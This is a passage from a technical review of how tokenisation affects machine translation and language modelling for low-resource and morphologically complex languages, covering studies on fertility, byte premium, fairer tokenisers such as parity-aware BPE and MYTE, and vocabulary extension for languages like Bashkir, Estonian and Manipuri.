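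### How data, grammar and tokens are connected

A shortage of text lowers translation quality directly, because the model has fewer sentences to learn from. It also raises fertility, because a language with little text usually makes up a small share of the tokeniser's training text and gets few vocabulary entries. High fertility can therefore be a symptom of scarce data. Grammar also affects both quality and fertility. A language that puts several endings on a word needs more tokens per word. Each complete form of the word is also rarer, which makes the language harder to learn from a small amount of text with any tokeniser.

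Tokenisation itself is responsible only for the damage that extra or badly placed splits do when the text and the language stay the same.

Languages still differ in token counts when their tokenisers are trained on equal amounts of text, so scarce data isn't the only cause of high counts. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* covers about 7,000 single-language tokenisers for 97 languages. At a vocabulary size of about 65,000, the proportion of spaces in a language's text accounted for 16% of the variation in token counts, probably because these tokenisers can't join tokens across a space.

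Some evidence also suggests that a better tokeniser improves translation without new data for the model. Sälevä and Lignos (2021), in *The Effectiveness of Morphology-aware Segmentation in Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, cite a 2020 experiment by Scherrer and colleagues on German and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany. BLEU rose steadily as the researchers trained the tokeniser on more text while keeping the translation model's training data the same. However, when Zhang and colleagues varied the training data for both the tokeniser and the model, the model's data mattered more.

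### A performance gap between two types of language

The Turkish word *arabaları* (the cars, as the object of a verb) consists of *araba* (car), *-lar* (plural) and *-ı* (object). Like other agglutinative languages, Turkish tends to use a separate ending for each piece of grammatical information. Spanish is fusional, meaning one ending often carries several pieces. The *-o* of *hablo* (I speak) marks person, number and tense.

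In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) investigated why language models do better on fusional languages. They first confirmed the gap in 1,989 small monolingual models covering 252 languages. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and were matched across languages. Fusional languages had lower perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. The gap remained after they allowed for model size, amount of data and language family. They found a similar gap in the test results of larger multilingual models.

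They considered three explanations: tokens might match the meaningful parts of words less well in agglutinative languages, tokenisers might use their vocabularies less efficiently, or the raw figures might overstate how much training text the models have.

To test how well tokens match word parts, they created MorphScore. It records whether the tokeniser splits each word in a test list at one particular boundary, usually between the stem and its ending. The Basque word *aldiz* divides into *aldi* and *z*, so the split *aldi*+*z* scores 1 and *al*+*diz* scores 0. The final score is the average over the words that the tokeniser splits. The 11 agglutinative languages tested averaged 66.3% and the 11 fusional ones 53.3%, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. MorphScore also had no significant correlation with perplexity.

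Inefficient tokenisation also explained little. Agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same sentences, and the number of tokens was unrelated to perplexity. A measure of how evenly the tokeniser used its vocabulary explained 3% of the variation in perplexity, while language type explained 10%.

### Correcting for the byte premium

Developers often measure training text in bytes, but some languages need more bytes than others for the same content. The byte premium expresses this difference:

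$$\text{byte premium} = \frac{\text{bytes in the text}}{\text{bytes in its English translation}}$$

A single phrase shows how the calculation works, although real measurements need long texts:

| Language | Phrase | Characters, with spaces | Bytes | Byte premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | in the house | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Basque | etxean | 6 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Greek | στο σπίτι | 9 | 17 | 1.42 |
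| Hindi | घर में | 6 | 16 | 1.33 |

The Hindi phrase has half as many characters as the English one but takes a third more bytes, because each Hindi character takes three bytes. For whole texts, Arnett and Bergen mention premiums of up to 5. A language with a premium of 3 needs 30 MB of text to match the content of 10 MB of English. A model trained on only 10 MB of that language would learn from a third as much content.

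Arnett and Bergen then examined Goldfish, a later set of single-language models whose developers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium. Average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones. They report that a gap this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so it isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. (The test statistic printed beside that figure implies about 24%, so one of the two is probably a misprint.) None of the other explanations reduced the gap as much, and they conclude that differences in data size, not grammar, are responsible, although the gap in Goldfish may still be real.

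The result comes from language models, not translation models. Translation data usually consists of sentence pairs, so a million pairs hold roughly comparable content in any script, and the byte premium matters less. But counting training text in tokens can cause a similar distortion. In the Omnilingual MT test, the larger vocabulary also meant that the model trained on more text in the same number of steps.

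### Objections and later results

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, object that Arnett and Bergen changed too many things between their tests. Only three languages appeared in all three tests. The Goldfish models also had larger vocabularies and tokenisers trained on different data, and any of these changes could have narrowed the gap. To isolate the effect of the byte premium, they propose training two models for each language with the same tokeniser, one on 10 MB of text and the other on 10 MB multiplied by the premium.

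They also argue against comparing perplexity between languages at all. For example, a Spanish sentence asking whether someone plays chess could become "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess" in English. If the Spanish sentence had a perplexity of 20 and the two English versions had perplexities of 22 and 18, which language looked easier would depend on the translation chosen.

MorphScore gives *araba*+*ları* a full score even though the plural and object endings are in one token, a weakness that matters most for agglutinative languages. Poelman and colleagues checked every boundary in words from 13 languages. In words with at least three parts, the Hungarian tokeniser split 71% of the boundaries after the stem but only 44% of the others, and the Finnish tokeniser split 37% and 20%. Ten of the 13 languages showed this pattern. When all boundaries were counted, agglutinative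 languages did not score consistently higher or lower than the others.

Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, extended MorphScore and added a penalty for unnecessary cuts. They compared its scores with the performance of existing multilingual models on seven tasks. How well tokens matched word parts explained at most 2.4% of the variation in performance, and better matches went with slightly worse performance. The extended MorphScore allows for a prefix, a stem and a suffix, but still treats a chain of endings as one suffix. *MoirfEolas and Críochscore* (2026) describes an alternative, developed for Turkish, that measures how many of the suffixes become separate tokens.

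Poelman and colleagues suggest another reason why agglutinative languages might be harder to predict. They counted how many different neighbours a token had within words, using European Parliament debates with the same content in 21 languages. Finnish, Hungarian and Estonian had the most, between 6.3 and 7.1 on average, compared with 2.1 for English. More possible neighbours should make the next token harder to guess, but Poelman and colleagues did not test whether this count predicts how well models perform.

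### What the Bashkir study can show

Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, related to Turkish and similar in grammar, but it uses the Cyrillic alphabet and has far less text. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) adapted several existing language models to Bashkir in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*. They tested the models on sorting articles into categories and asked three native speakers to rate the models' generated text. The classification scores are macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight and has a maximum of 1. Ranges cover different models or training settings.

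| | Three GPT-2 models | Mistral-7B | YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility in Bashkir | 7.80 | 4.81 | 3.80 |
| Fertility in Turkish | 3.58 | 3.75 | 3.22 |
| Telling news from analysis | 0.693–0.699 | 0.681–0.721 | 0.736–0.748 |
| Sorting into 19 topics | 0.071–0.122 | 0.282–0.298 | 0.332–0.368 |
| Native speakers' rating, out of 5 | 1.36–1.75 | 2.52 | 3.28 |
| Parameters | 82–355 million | 7 billion | 8 billion |

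Models with lower fertility generally did better, though in one setting Mistral scored below the GPT-2 models at telling news from analysis. The last row of the table suggests that differences in training could explain this pattern instead. The Yandex model had also learned from a lot of Russian, and the researchers retrained the GPT-2 models in full but adjusted only a small set of added parameters in the two larger ones. Arabov and Khaybullina describe the link with fertility as a correlation.

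Tokenisation may have directly put GPT-2 at a disadvantage, because the models read only the first 128 tokens of each article, which is about 16 Bashkir words for GPT-2 and 34 for the Yandex model. GPT-2 therefore classified articles from about half as much text. A higher limit might have removed this disadvantage without changing the tokeniser.

Arabov and Khaybullina compared tokenisers by fertility, the average number of tokens per word, which ranged from 3.00 to 3.75 for Turkish and from 2.92 to 7.80 for Bashkir. Since the two languages build words in similar ways, grammar can't explain most of the difference. Arabov and Khaybullina attribute it to the shortage of Bashkir text, but the alphabet may also contribute, since Cyrillic letters take two bytes each. The T-lite-2.1 tokeniser needed slightly fewer tokens per word for Bashkir than for Turkish, so neither the grammar nor the alphabet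 makes high fertility inevitable. The comparison between the two languages covers only token counts, because the researchers didn't test the models' performance in Turkish.

### What token activation can show

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, studied translation directly. They tested 15 models on 22 translation directions, with 3,000 sentences for each. Instead of fertility, they measured how much of a model's vocabulary a language uses, which they call the token activation rate:

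$$\text{TAR} = \frac{\text{number of different tokens used for the text}}{\text{number of tokens in the vocabulary}}$$

A sample of 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in Qwen3-4B's vocabulary, a rate of 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had low rates in nearly every model, and translations involving them tended to score badly. For each model, Qian and Scherrer added the rates of the source and target languages and compared the totals with COMET scores. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.72 and were significant for all but one model. COMET scores also tended to be lower for language pairs whose sentence structures differed more, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.59.

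The activation rate can't separate tokenisation from data, because Qian and Scherrer designed it as a substitute for unpublished figures on training data. In two models whose developers had published those figures, languages with higher activation rates tended to have a larger share of the training text (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.67). A low rate may therefore go with bad translation simply because the model saw little of the language. The test texts also differed between language pairs, and included talks, official documents and news.

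The models that write out their reasoning before translating wrote more of it when the target language had a low activation rate. Longer reasoning was associated with larger COMET gains in two Qwen models but with losses in DeepSeek-V3.2, so extra computation doesn't reliably make up for poor coverage of a language. Qian and Scherrer describe their findings as correlations.

### Splitting words where the grammar does

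If fine or careless splitting does harm, tokens that match stems and endings should improve translation. A model that always sees *etxean* (in the house) as *etxe*+*a*+*n* can apply what it learns about each part to other words that contain it. Sälevä and Lignos cite two studies of English and German that found such a benefit. One added rules for prefixes, suffixes and compounds to BPE and gained about 0.5 BLEU, and the other added a full grammatical analysis and gained more than 1 BLEU.

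Other experiments have found no benefit from splitting words according to their structure. *Morphological and Language-Agnostic Word Segmentation for NMT* (Macháček, Vidra and Bojar, 2018) compared two ordinary subword methods with two based on word structure for German-to-Czech translation, and the ordinary methods did better.

Sälevä and Lignos ran a more controlled test with less data. They translated between English and Nepali, Sinhala and Kazakh, changing only how they split the words. They gave every method a vocabulary of about 5,000 tokens and trained each model from five random starting points. LMVR and MORSEL are programs that look for stems and endings in plain text, without a dictionary. The table shows average BLEU for translation into English:

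| Source language | Sentence pairs | BPE | LMVR | MORSEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakh | 222,000 | 10.68 | 9.42 | 10.44 |
| Nepali | 564,000 | 8.46 | 7.84 | 5.30 |
| Sinhala | 647,000 | 7.76 | 7.24 | 7.78 |

Across all translation directions, LMVR lowered BLEU by an estimated 0.26 points and MORSEL by an estimated 0.12, compared with BPE. The estimate for MORSEL was too uncertain to rule out no difference. All systems translated badly, so the test could easily have missed a small benefit.

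The programs also made mistakes. LMVR split "slowly" into *s*+*low*+*ly* and "started" into *st*+*ar*+*ted*. The experiment therefore shows that these automatic methods don't reliably beat BPE, but not whether correct splits would. Sälevä and Lignos suggest testing tools built with expert knowledge of each language.

In *வேர்ச்சொல் (VerChol)*, Raja (2026) describes a tokeniser of that kind for Tamil, with a dictionary of about 12,000 roots and 266 suffixes. It averaged 1.89 tokens per word with a vocabulary of 13,000, compared with 2.85 for BPE with 16,000. The test counted each of 483,000 different words once, however common it was, which gives rare words far more weight than they have in ordinary text. Raja reports only token counts, so it isn't known whether a model would translate better with this tokeniser.

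Knowledge of grammar can also improve translation without changing the tokens. Arabov and Khaybullina cite a 2025 system by Isangulov and colleagues that combines a language model with formal rules for Bashkir word forms. The system raised an existing translator's BLEU score from 16.14 to 25.71 without retraining the translator. Such systems may therefore partly correct poor word endings even when the tokeniser splits them badly.

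### An experiment that would isolate tokenisation

To measure the effect of tokenisation, researchers need to change the tokeniser while keeping the language, the sentences and the model the same. They also need to repeat the test in languages that differ in grammar and in how much text they have. The European Parliament debates would suit this, since about 211,000 lines have the same content in 21 languages, including Finnish, Hungarian, Estonian and Spanish. Basque isn't among them, so it would need a similar collection.

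Researchers could train models to translate from each language into English, using a fixed English tokeniser, so that all the scores use the same references. For the other language, they would train several tokenisers on separate text, with token parities of, for example, 1, 1.5 and 2. All the models would have embedding tables of the same size, with some rows unused if necessary, and would train on the sentences the same number of times, to keep the number of parameters and the amount of text constant. The researchers would need to train each model from several random starting points.

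If $S_{l,n}(p)$ is the score for language $l$ with $n$ sentence pairs and a token parity of $p$, the effect of halving the number of tokens is

$$T_{l,n} = S_{l,n}(1) - S_{l,n}(2)$$

Suppose Finnish scores 23 at a parity of 1 and 20 at a parity of 2, while Spanish scores 31 and 30. If an existing tokeniser gives Finnish a parity of 2 and Spanish a parity of 1, the gap is 11 points. Lowering Finnish to a parity of 1 would remove 3 of those points. The other 8 would have to come from something else, such as grammar or how closely each language is related to English, because the amount and content of the text are the same.

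Repeating the test with 20,000 lines would show whether the effect depends on the amount of data. $T$ could become negative, because each long token would appear only a few times in a small training set. The researchers should also translate in the opposite direction, since tokenisation may matter more when translating into a language than out of it. In that direction, they should compare scores only within each target language.

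A further comparison would keep the number of tokens per sentence constant and change only where words are split. One version would use BPE, another would use boundaries checked by linguists, and a third would split words at random. If the linguists' boundaries gave the best translations, matching the grammar would have value in itself. If BPE did just as well and both beat the random splits, splitting words into frequent pieces would be enough, whether or not the pieces matched the grammar.

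## What changing the tokeniser does for low-resource languages

Developers can improve tokenisation for a poorly served language by designing a fairer tokeniser and training a new model with it, or by adding tokens to an existing model. Both reliably reduce the number of tokens needed to represent a text, but their effect on translation is much less predictable. In the main comparison of fairer tokenisers, the method with the most even token counts across languages led to worse translations on average than ordinary BPE.

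### Choosing each merge for the worst-served language

Ordinary BPE favours the languages with the most text. Parity-aware BPE avoids this by choosing a language before it chooses a pair:

1. It tokenises a set of sentences that exist in every language and measures how well each language is compressed.
2. It picks the language with the worst compression, meaning the most tokens for the same content.
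3. It joins the pair that shortens that language's text the most.
4. It applies the merge to all the languages and starts again, until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size.

Suppose the training text contains "in the house" 99 times and its Hindi translation, घर में, once. Not counting spaces, the English takes 10 bytes and the Hindi 15. Every pair of neighbouring letters in the English occurs 99 times, while the most common pair of Hindi bytes occurs 4 times. If ordinary BPE can make only seven merges, it uses them all on English. The English phrase shrinks to three tokens, one per word, and the Hindi stays at 15, so the token parity is 5.

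Parity-aware BPE divides the same seven merges differently. In this example, ties go to English:

| Merge | Language chosen | English tokens | Hindi tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | Hindi | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | Hindi | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | English | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | Hindi | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | English | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | Hindi | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | English | 7 | 8 |

Parity falls to 8/7, or 1.14. But the whole training text now takes 701 tokens instead of 312, because nearly all of it is English. Real vocabularies have room for tens of thousands of merges, so the increase is much smaller. The basic version of the method also needs the same sentences in every language, and these may not exist for a low-resource language.

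### Codes for word parts, and models without a vocabulary

A byte-level model such as ByT5 has no merges and treats each byte as a token. The languages are still unequal, because token parity in such a model equals the byte premium.

MYTE (Morphology-Driven Byte Encoding) keeps the byte-level model but changes how text is encoded as bytes. The usual standard, UTF-8, assigns bytes to characters. MYTE uses a program to find recurring word parts in plain text, lists 4,096 of them for each language and gives them short byte codes. The number of word parts in a sentence varies less between languages than the number of bytes, so the encoded texts are closer in length. *Equity with Efficiency* cites the method's original tests, in which MYTE shortened the encoded text in all 99 languages, by 1% for Vietnamese and Chinese and by nearly 70% for Burmese. The worst parity with English fell from 3.5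 to 1.7.

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) groups bytes into patches. A small network estimates how predictable the next byte is, and a new patch starts where prediction becomes difficult. The main model processes one vector per patch, while smaller networks convert bytes into patches and back. Predictable stretches form long patches, which saves computation. The saving depends on training the small network on enough text in the language, since otherwise almost every byte is hard to predict. In its original tests, BLT scored 2 BLEU points higher than Llama 3 in translation into English.

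### Four methods on eleven Southeast Asian languages

The original studies each compared one of these methods with an older tokeniser. *Equity with Efficiency* compares all three with ordinary BPE, and with one another, under the same conditions. The researchers trained four models of about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on the same 100 million sentences in English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia. English made up almost 90% of the text. They then trained each model on 111 million sentence pairs, each matching English with one of the other languages, with 4 to 13 million pairs per language.

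Both BPE vocabularies had about 90,000 entries, and MYTE had about 90,000 word parts. The tokenisers were trained on a separate set of a million sentences, with languages in their natural proportions, so 604,793 of them were in English and only 236 in Lao.

Besides parity, the researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If $c_i$ is the average number of tokens per sentence in language $i$, $n$ is the number of languages and $\bar{c}$ is the mean of the $c_i$, then

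$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|c_i - c_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{c}}$$

If three languages need 30, 30 and 60 tokens for the same sentence, $G$ is 120/720, or 0.17. It is 0 whether all three need 30 tokens or 300, so it measures equality and not efficiency.

| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | MYTE | BLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token parity | 1.73 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2.87 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.220 | 0.028 | 0.086 | 0.212 |
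| Tokens (or patches) in the training text | 72 billion | 82 billion | 269 billion | 42 billion |
| Training time, in hours on the same hardware | 68 | 87 | 300 | 160 |
| BLEU from English | 13.39 | 11.36 | 14.77 | 10.82 |
| BLEU into English | 12.78 | 12.19 | 13.81 | 11.70 |
| chrF from English | 36.92 | 33.05 | 38.87 | 30.32 |
| chrF into English | 37.73 | 34.51 | 34.58 | 32.57 |

Token parity did not predict translation quality well. MYTE and parity-aware BPE had almost the same parity, but in translation from English MYTE came first, ordinary BPE second and parity-aware BPE third. MYTE achieved parity by making text long in every language, including English, and took more than four times as long to train as ordinary BPE. It produced 269 billion codes from roughly 203 billion bytes of original text, although it should shorten text. Some of the extra training time may therefore come from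 this particular implementation.

BLT had the worst parity, probably because its small network had seen so little text in most of the languages.

The average for parity-aware BPE hides a split between languages. This table shows BLEU for translation from English, with the languages in order of how much text the models first learned from:

| Language | Sentences in the first training | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware BPE | Difference |
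|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.2 million | 30.20 | 22.78 | −7.42 |
| Indonesian | 1.2 million | 27.72 | 26.47 | −1.25 |
| Vietnamese | 1.0 million | 32.51 | 18.30 | −14.21 |
| Thai | 559,000 | 6.90 | 5.64 | −1.26 |
| Malay | 165,000 | 23.10 | 21.04 | −2.06 |
| Tamil | 68,000 | 2.56 | 4.38 | +1.82 |
| Tagalog | 59,000 | 8.05 | 9.11 | +1.06 |
| Burmese | 35,000 | 0.58 | 1.30 | +0.72 |
| Khmer | 28,000 | 1.45 | 2.56 | +1.11 |
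| Lao | 10,000 | 0.82 | 2.01 | +1.19 |

The five languages with the least text all did better with parity-aware BPE than with ordinary BPE, and the other five did worse. Vietnamese and Chinese account for most of the losses. Without them, the two methods average almost the same, at 9.1 for parity-aware BPE and 8.9 for ordinary BPE.

The gains in translation into Tamil, Burmese, Khmer and Lao also appear in chrF. Lao's score, for example, rose from 13.8 to 19.6. But translations into these four languages are hardly usable with either tokeniser, as their BLEU scores are below 5. Tagalog's chrF fell. Translation out of Tamil, Burmese, Khmer and Lao scored lower on both measures with parity-aware BPE, so the more even tokenisation gave a small benefit only in translation into these languages.

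The design rules out differences in training text as an explanation, but not differences in computation, so MYTE's lead may come partly from the extra processing its long sequences required. The researchers also trained all four models on 38 billion tokens each and report the same conclusions, but they don't give the scores.

Each method had only one trained model, and the significance tests cover only the choice of test sentences. Another training run could give different results, and the size of the 14-point drop for Vietnamese makes this a real possibility. The Chinese scores are also hard to interpret because, from English into Chinese, ordinary BPE beat MYTE by 12 BLEU points but lost to it by 16 chrF points.

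The ranking also changed on tasks other than translation. Ordinary BPE did best on all three English tests. MYTE did best at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it scored close to chance at choosing the right ending for a story.

A larger vocabulary reduced the advantage of parity-aware BPE in token counts. Increasing the vocabulary from 45,000 to 135,000 entries improved ordinary BPE's average parity from 1.93 to 1.61 but worsened parity-aware BPE's from 1.15 to 1.25. Parity-aware BPE chooses merges only for the worst-served language, so English token counts can still fall faster than those of other languages. Merges chosen for Malay or Tagalog may also reduce the number of tokens in English words, since all three languages use the Latin alphabet.

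### A separate tokeniser for each language

Developers can build a separate tokeniser for each language and switch between them, instead of balancing languages within one tokeniser. In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) trained BPE tokenisers for 21 languages, each with 8,000 entries and its own rule for splitting text. The French rule, for instance, keeps *l'école* (the school) together, so BPE can make it a single token. They then combined the vocabularies, storing each shared token once, which reduced the total from 168,000 entries to 119,716. A language label determines which tokeniser splits each text.

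They compared this with Llama 3's tokeniser in otherwise identical models with about a billion parameters outside the embedding tables. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks, which did not include translation, rose in 18 of the 21 languages, and English accuracy was maintained with only 8,000 vocabulary entries. Ordinary shared tokenisers trained on the same 21 languages also beat Llama 3's in most of them, so part of the gain came from fitting the tokeniser to the languages rather than from separating them.

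Translation is a harder test for separate tokenisers because it puts two languages in one text. In *To Each Language Its Tokenizer*, Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) built a large vocabulary for 21 European languages that lets users extract the 24,000 entries for any one language, or the entries for several. For their first model, they encoded each text using only its own language's tokens and limited the model's output to those tokens.

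This model failed at translation, scoring 1.0 from English into Bulgarian, compared with 26.1 for a model with an ordinary shared tokeniser. It scored 2.8 against 35.3 into Danish, and 15.0 against 32.4 into French. Much of its output was in English or a mixture of languages, because it had never had to choose between the tokens of two languages during training.

Signe and colleagues solved this by adding the vocabularies of two other languages to about half of the training batches. Scores for translation from English into six languages then averaged 25.3, the same as with the shared tokeniser.

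The benefit was in speed. Gemma 3's tokeniser splits Telugu text into 61% more tokens than one trained on Telugu alone, and a model with half a billion parameters takes 2.5 times as long to process the text. With the extracted Telugu vocabulary, the time was within 4% of the Telugu-only tokeniser's. Signe and colleagues report only token counts and processing times for Telugu and five other languages with less text, and describe their trial runs in these languages as too noisy to draw conclusions about quality.

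### Added tokens that never appear

Training a new model is expensive, so developers often extend the vocabulary of an existing one. This greatly improved Meta's Omnilingual MT system, but the Llama 2 models that Lu and colleagues trained for only a short time got worse.

The usual way to extend a tokeniser to a new language is to train a separate one on that language and append the tokens that the old one lacks. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) shows that some of these tokens can never appear, because BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, with the old ones first. If the old merges split *information* into *inform*+*ation*, the new tokens *infor* and *mation* cannot be used for that word, because the *m* is already part of *inform*.

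In tests with 70 languages and four tokenisers, the usual method of adding tokens left about 4% to 10% of them impossible to produce through merges. Some tokenisers can still use such a token when it matches a whole word. Purason and colleagues recommend continuing BPE training from the old tokeniser's splits, as Meta did, which leaves no unreachable tokens. For the same number of added tokens, the usual method split text into up to 9.6% more tokens on average than continued training did.

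They then tested translation between English and Estonian with two Llama 3.2 models. They replaced 16,000 little-used tokens with Estonian ones, so the vocabulary stayed the same size, and trained every version on the same 24 billion characters. The test therefore avoids the differences in text and parameters that complicate the Omnilingual MT result. Scores are in COMET:

| Model | Tokeniser | English to Estonian | Estonian to English |
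|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Original | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| | Usual extension | 0.790 | 0.809 |
| | Continued BPE | 0.796 | 0.803 |
| 3 billion parameters | Original | 0.835 | 0.830 |
| | Usual extension | 0.818 | 0.831 |
| | Continued BPE | 0.822 | 0.829 |

Continued BPE cut the number of Estonian tokens by about 40%, and changing the tokeniser reduced training time by 26%. Translation did not clearly improve (the margins of error are between 0.005 and 0.008), and the larger model became slightly worse at writing Estonian. Estonian uses the Latin alphabet and did not start out split into single bytes, so a language such as Khmer might have gained more.

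### Fitting new embeddings into an old model

Most developers set each new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces the old tokeniser split it into, as Meta did. The rest of the model hasn't been trained on these new embeddings, so performance drops at first.

*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Liquid AI recovered a model's performance after expanding its vocabulary from 65,000 to 128,000 tokens. Immediately after the change, the model's average score on eight benchmarks fell from 44.7 to 38.9. The company first trained only the new embeddings, on 600 billion tokens, which brought the score back to 43.7. Training the whole model on another 400 billion tokens raised it to 48.3, though the extra training would probably have produced some of that improvement with any vocabulary.

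Accuracy on exam questions in Vietnamese, one of the languages the old tokeniser handled badly, rose from 35.8% to 47.4%. Accuracy changed by less than two points in the languages the model already supported well.

Two variants of the procedure performed much worse. When Smith and colleagues let the old embeddings change during the first stage as well, the programming score was 1.8 instead of 43.9. They think the old embeddings drifted away from what the frozen layers could use. When they made the second stage mostly English, the score on an English maths test was 27.0 instead of 61.8, and the model's output was more repetitive.

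In both cases, scores on two large multiple-choice tests stayed level or improved, but writing got worse. A developer who checks an extended model only with multiple-choice questions could miss this. Translation also requires writing, but Smith and colleagues did not test translation itself.

### When extension improves reading but harms writing

Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment*, extended OLMo 3, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, to ten languages at once. The usual method, with about 48,000 new tokens and averaged starting embeddings, reduced average token parity from 5.79 to 2.40. They trained the original and extended versions on the same number of tokens from about 90 million sentence pairs, then measured translation in chrF++:

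| Language | Token parity, before and after | From English, original | From English, extended | Into English, original | Into English, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer | 8.72 → 3.47 | 23.28 | 13.94 | 43.57 | 41.82 |
| Belarusian | 3.50 → 2.06 | 33.15 | 24.16 | 47.84 | 49.48 |
| Lao | 9.54 → 2.96 | 26.62 | 19.71 | 47.46 | 49.37 |
| Amharic | 7.59 → 3.25 | 30.05 | 24.26 | 48.64 | 52.99 |
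| Tamil | 7.64 → 2.73 | 50.41 | 47.32 | 43.62 | 54.79 |
| Spanish | 1.54 → 1.38 | 52.75 | 52.96 | 56.43 | 57.10 |
| Average of all ten | 5.79 → 2.40 | 37.93 | 34.21 | 50.24 | 52.17 |

The extension helped the model read most of the languages but made it worse at writing seven of the ten. In the Omnilingual MT test, writing gained more than reading. The studies differ in their models, training text and amount of training, so the reason for the difference is unclear. OLMo's new tokens may have had too few training examples, which tends to harm writing more than reading. Using fewer tokens is not enough to improve writing, since Khmer had one of the largest reductions in tokens and the largest loss in writing.

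Soegeng and colleagues' proposed method, MATE, adds whole words instead of BPE pieces. It pairs each new word with an English one, and the two share seven-eighths of the numbers in their embeddings throughout training. The average score was 52.90 for translation into English and 37.62 for translation from English; the latter was not significantly different from the original model's. In translation from English, the score for Lao rose to 33.65, but the score for Amharic fell to 22.79.

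The link to English can't be the only reason MATE avoided the damage. When the same words were added with random starting embeddings and no link to English, the model still scored 37.97 on translation from English. Whole words may therefore be safer additions than BPE pieces. But MATE adds about 380,000 words, eight times as many entries as the usual method adds in this test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of token type.

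### Choosing which words to add

A study of Manipuri, a language of north-eastern India with about 3 million speakers, supports the idea that the choice of tokens matters. Singh, Singh and Sarmah (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Reducing Fertility in LLMs for Manipuri Machine Translation*, looked for words that are easy to predict but take many tokens. They ranked words of at least three tokens by

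$$\eta(w) = \frac{I(w)}{\phi(w)}$$

where $\phi(w)$ is the number of tokens in word $w$ and $I(w)$ is its average information in bits, which is low if the preceding words make it easy to guess. A word with 4 bits and four tokens scores 1, while one with 12 bits and three tokens scores 4. They added the lowest-scoring words first and trained BLOOM, a general language model, to translate from English into Manipuri with about 22,000 sentence pairs. They also ran the test on 30,000 pairs from the Bible:

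| Tokens added | Fertility, main test | BLEU, main test | BLEU, Bible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 27.71 | 28.76 |
| 1,000 words | 1.97 | 28.73 | 28.98 |
| 3,000 words | 1.62 | 29.52 | 29.43 |
| 4,000 words | 1.54 | 27.60 | 29.09 |
| 3,000 most frequent BPE tokens | 1.63 | 24.64 | 25.89 |

The 3,000 selected words and the 3,000 frequent BPE tokens shortened the text almost equally, but their scores differed by nearly 5 BLEU points on the main test. Even 3,000 words chosen at random scored 27.09, slightly below the unchanged model but above the BPE tokens. Singh and colleagues suggest that new BPE tokens change how the tokeniser splits many informative words that the model already represents well, while a whole-word token mostly affects only its own word.

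The drop between 3,000 and 4,000 words may partly be chance, since it was much smaller on the Bible text. But Llama 3's scores also rose and then fell as more words were added, peaking at between 1,000 and 2,000 added words for Manipuri, Assamese and Marathi. With 3,000 added words, Llama 3 produced Manipuri 2.76 times as fast as before.

Starting embeddings mattered more here than in the OLMo test. Using random values instead of averages lowered the best Manipuri score from 29.52 to 26.19. Training on 22,000 sentence pairs leaves little opportunity to correct poor starting values, whereas OLMo had tens of millions.

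### Replacing the whole tokeniser

Developers can also replace the tokeniser entirely. In *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA*, Garcia Gilabert, Liao and colleagues (2025) did this to add Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Bhojpuri, an Indian language related to Hindi, to SalamandraTA, a translation model for 38 European languages built on Salamandra. The old and new vocabularies shared more than 58% of their tokens, which kept their embeddings. Every other token started with the average of all existing embeddings. They then trained the model on a further 390 million sentence pairs.

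On the six translation directions that both versions covered, COMET fell by an average of 1.09 points on a scale of 100. Most of the drop appeared during the final training on translation instructions. Before that stage, the new version was only about 0.4 points behind. The two versions used different instructions, which may have caused more of the loss than the change of tokeniser did. The new languages and the extra sentence pairs could also have contributed.

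Translation into Bhojpuri depended heavily on training text in Hindi, a related language. The model scored 9.32 BLEU from English into Bhojpuri when the additional training included English–Hindi sentence pairs, but only 0.35 when it didn't. The new tokeniser covered Bhojpuri in both cases.

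## What equal treatment of languages would require

Better tokenisers even out token counts between languages more reliably than translation quality. Anyone who wants developers to treat languages equally therefore has to say what should be equal. It could be the number of tokens a text needs, the price and speed of processing it, the quality of the translation, or whether speakers of each language have a usable system.

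### Four kinds of equality

A model can use similar numbers of tokens for two languages and still translate one of them much worse. In the Southeast Asian comparison, parity-aware BPE brought the token counts of eleven languages close together, but translations into Lao and Burmese were hardly usable.

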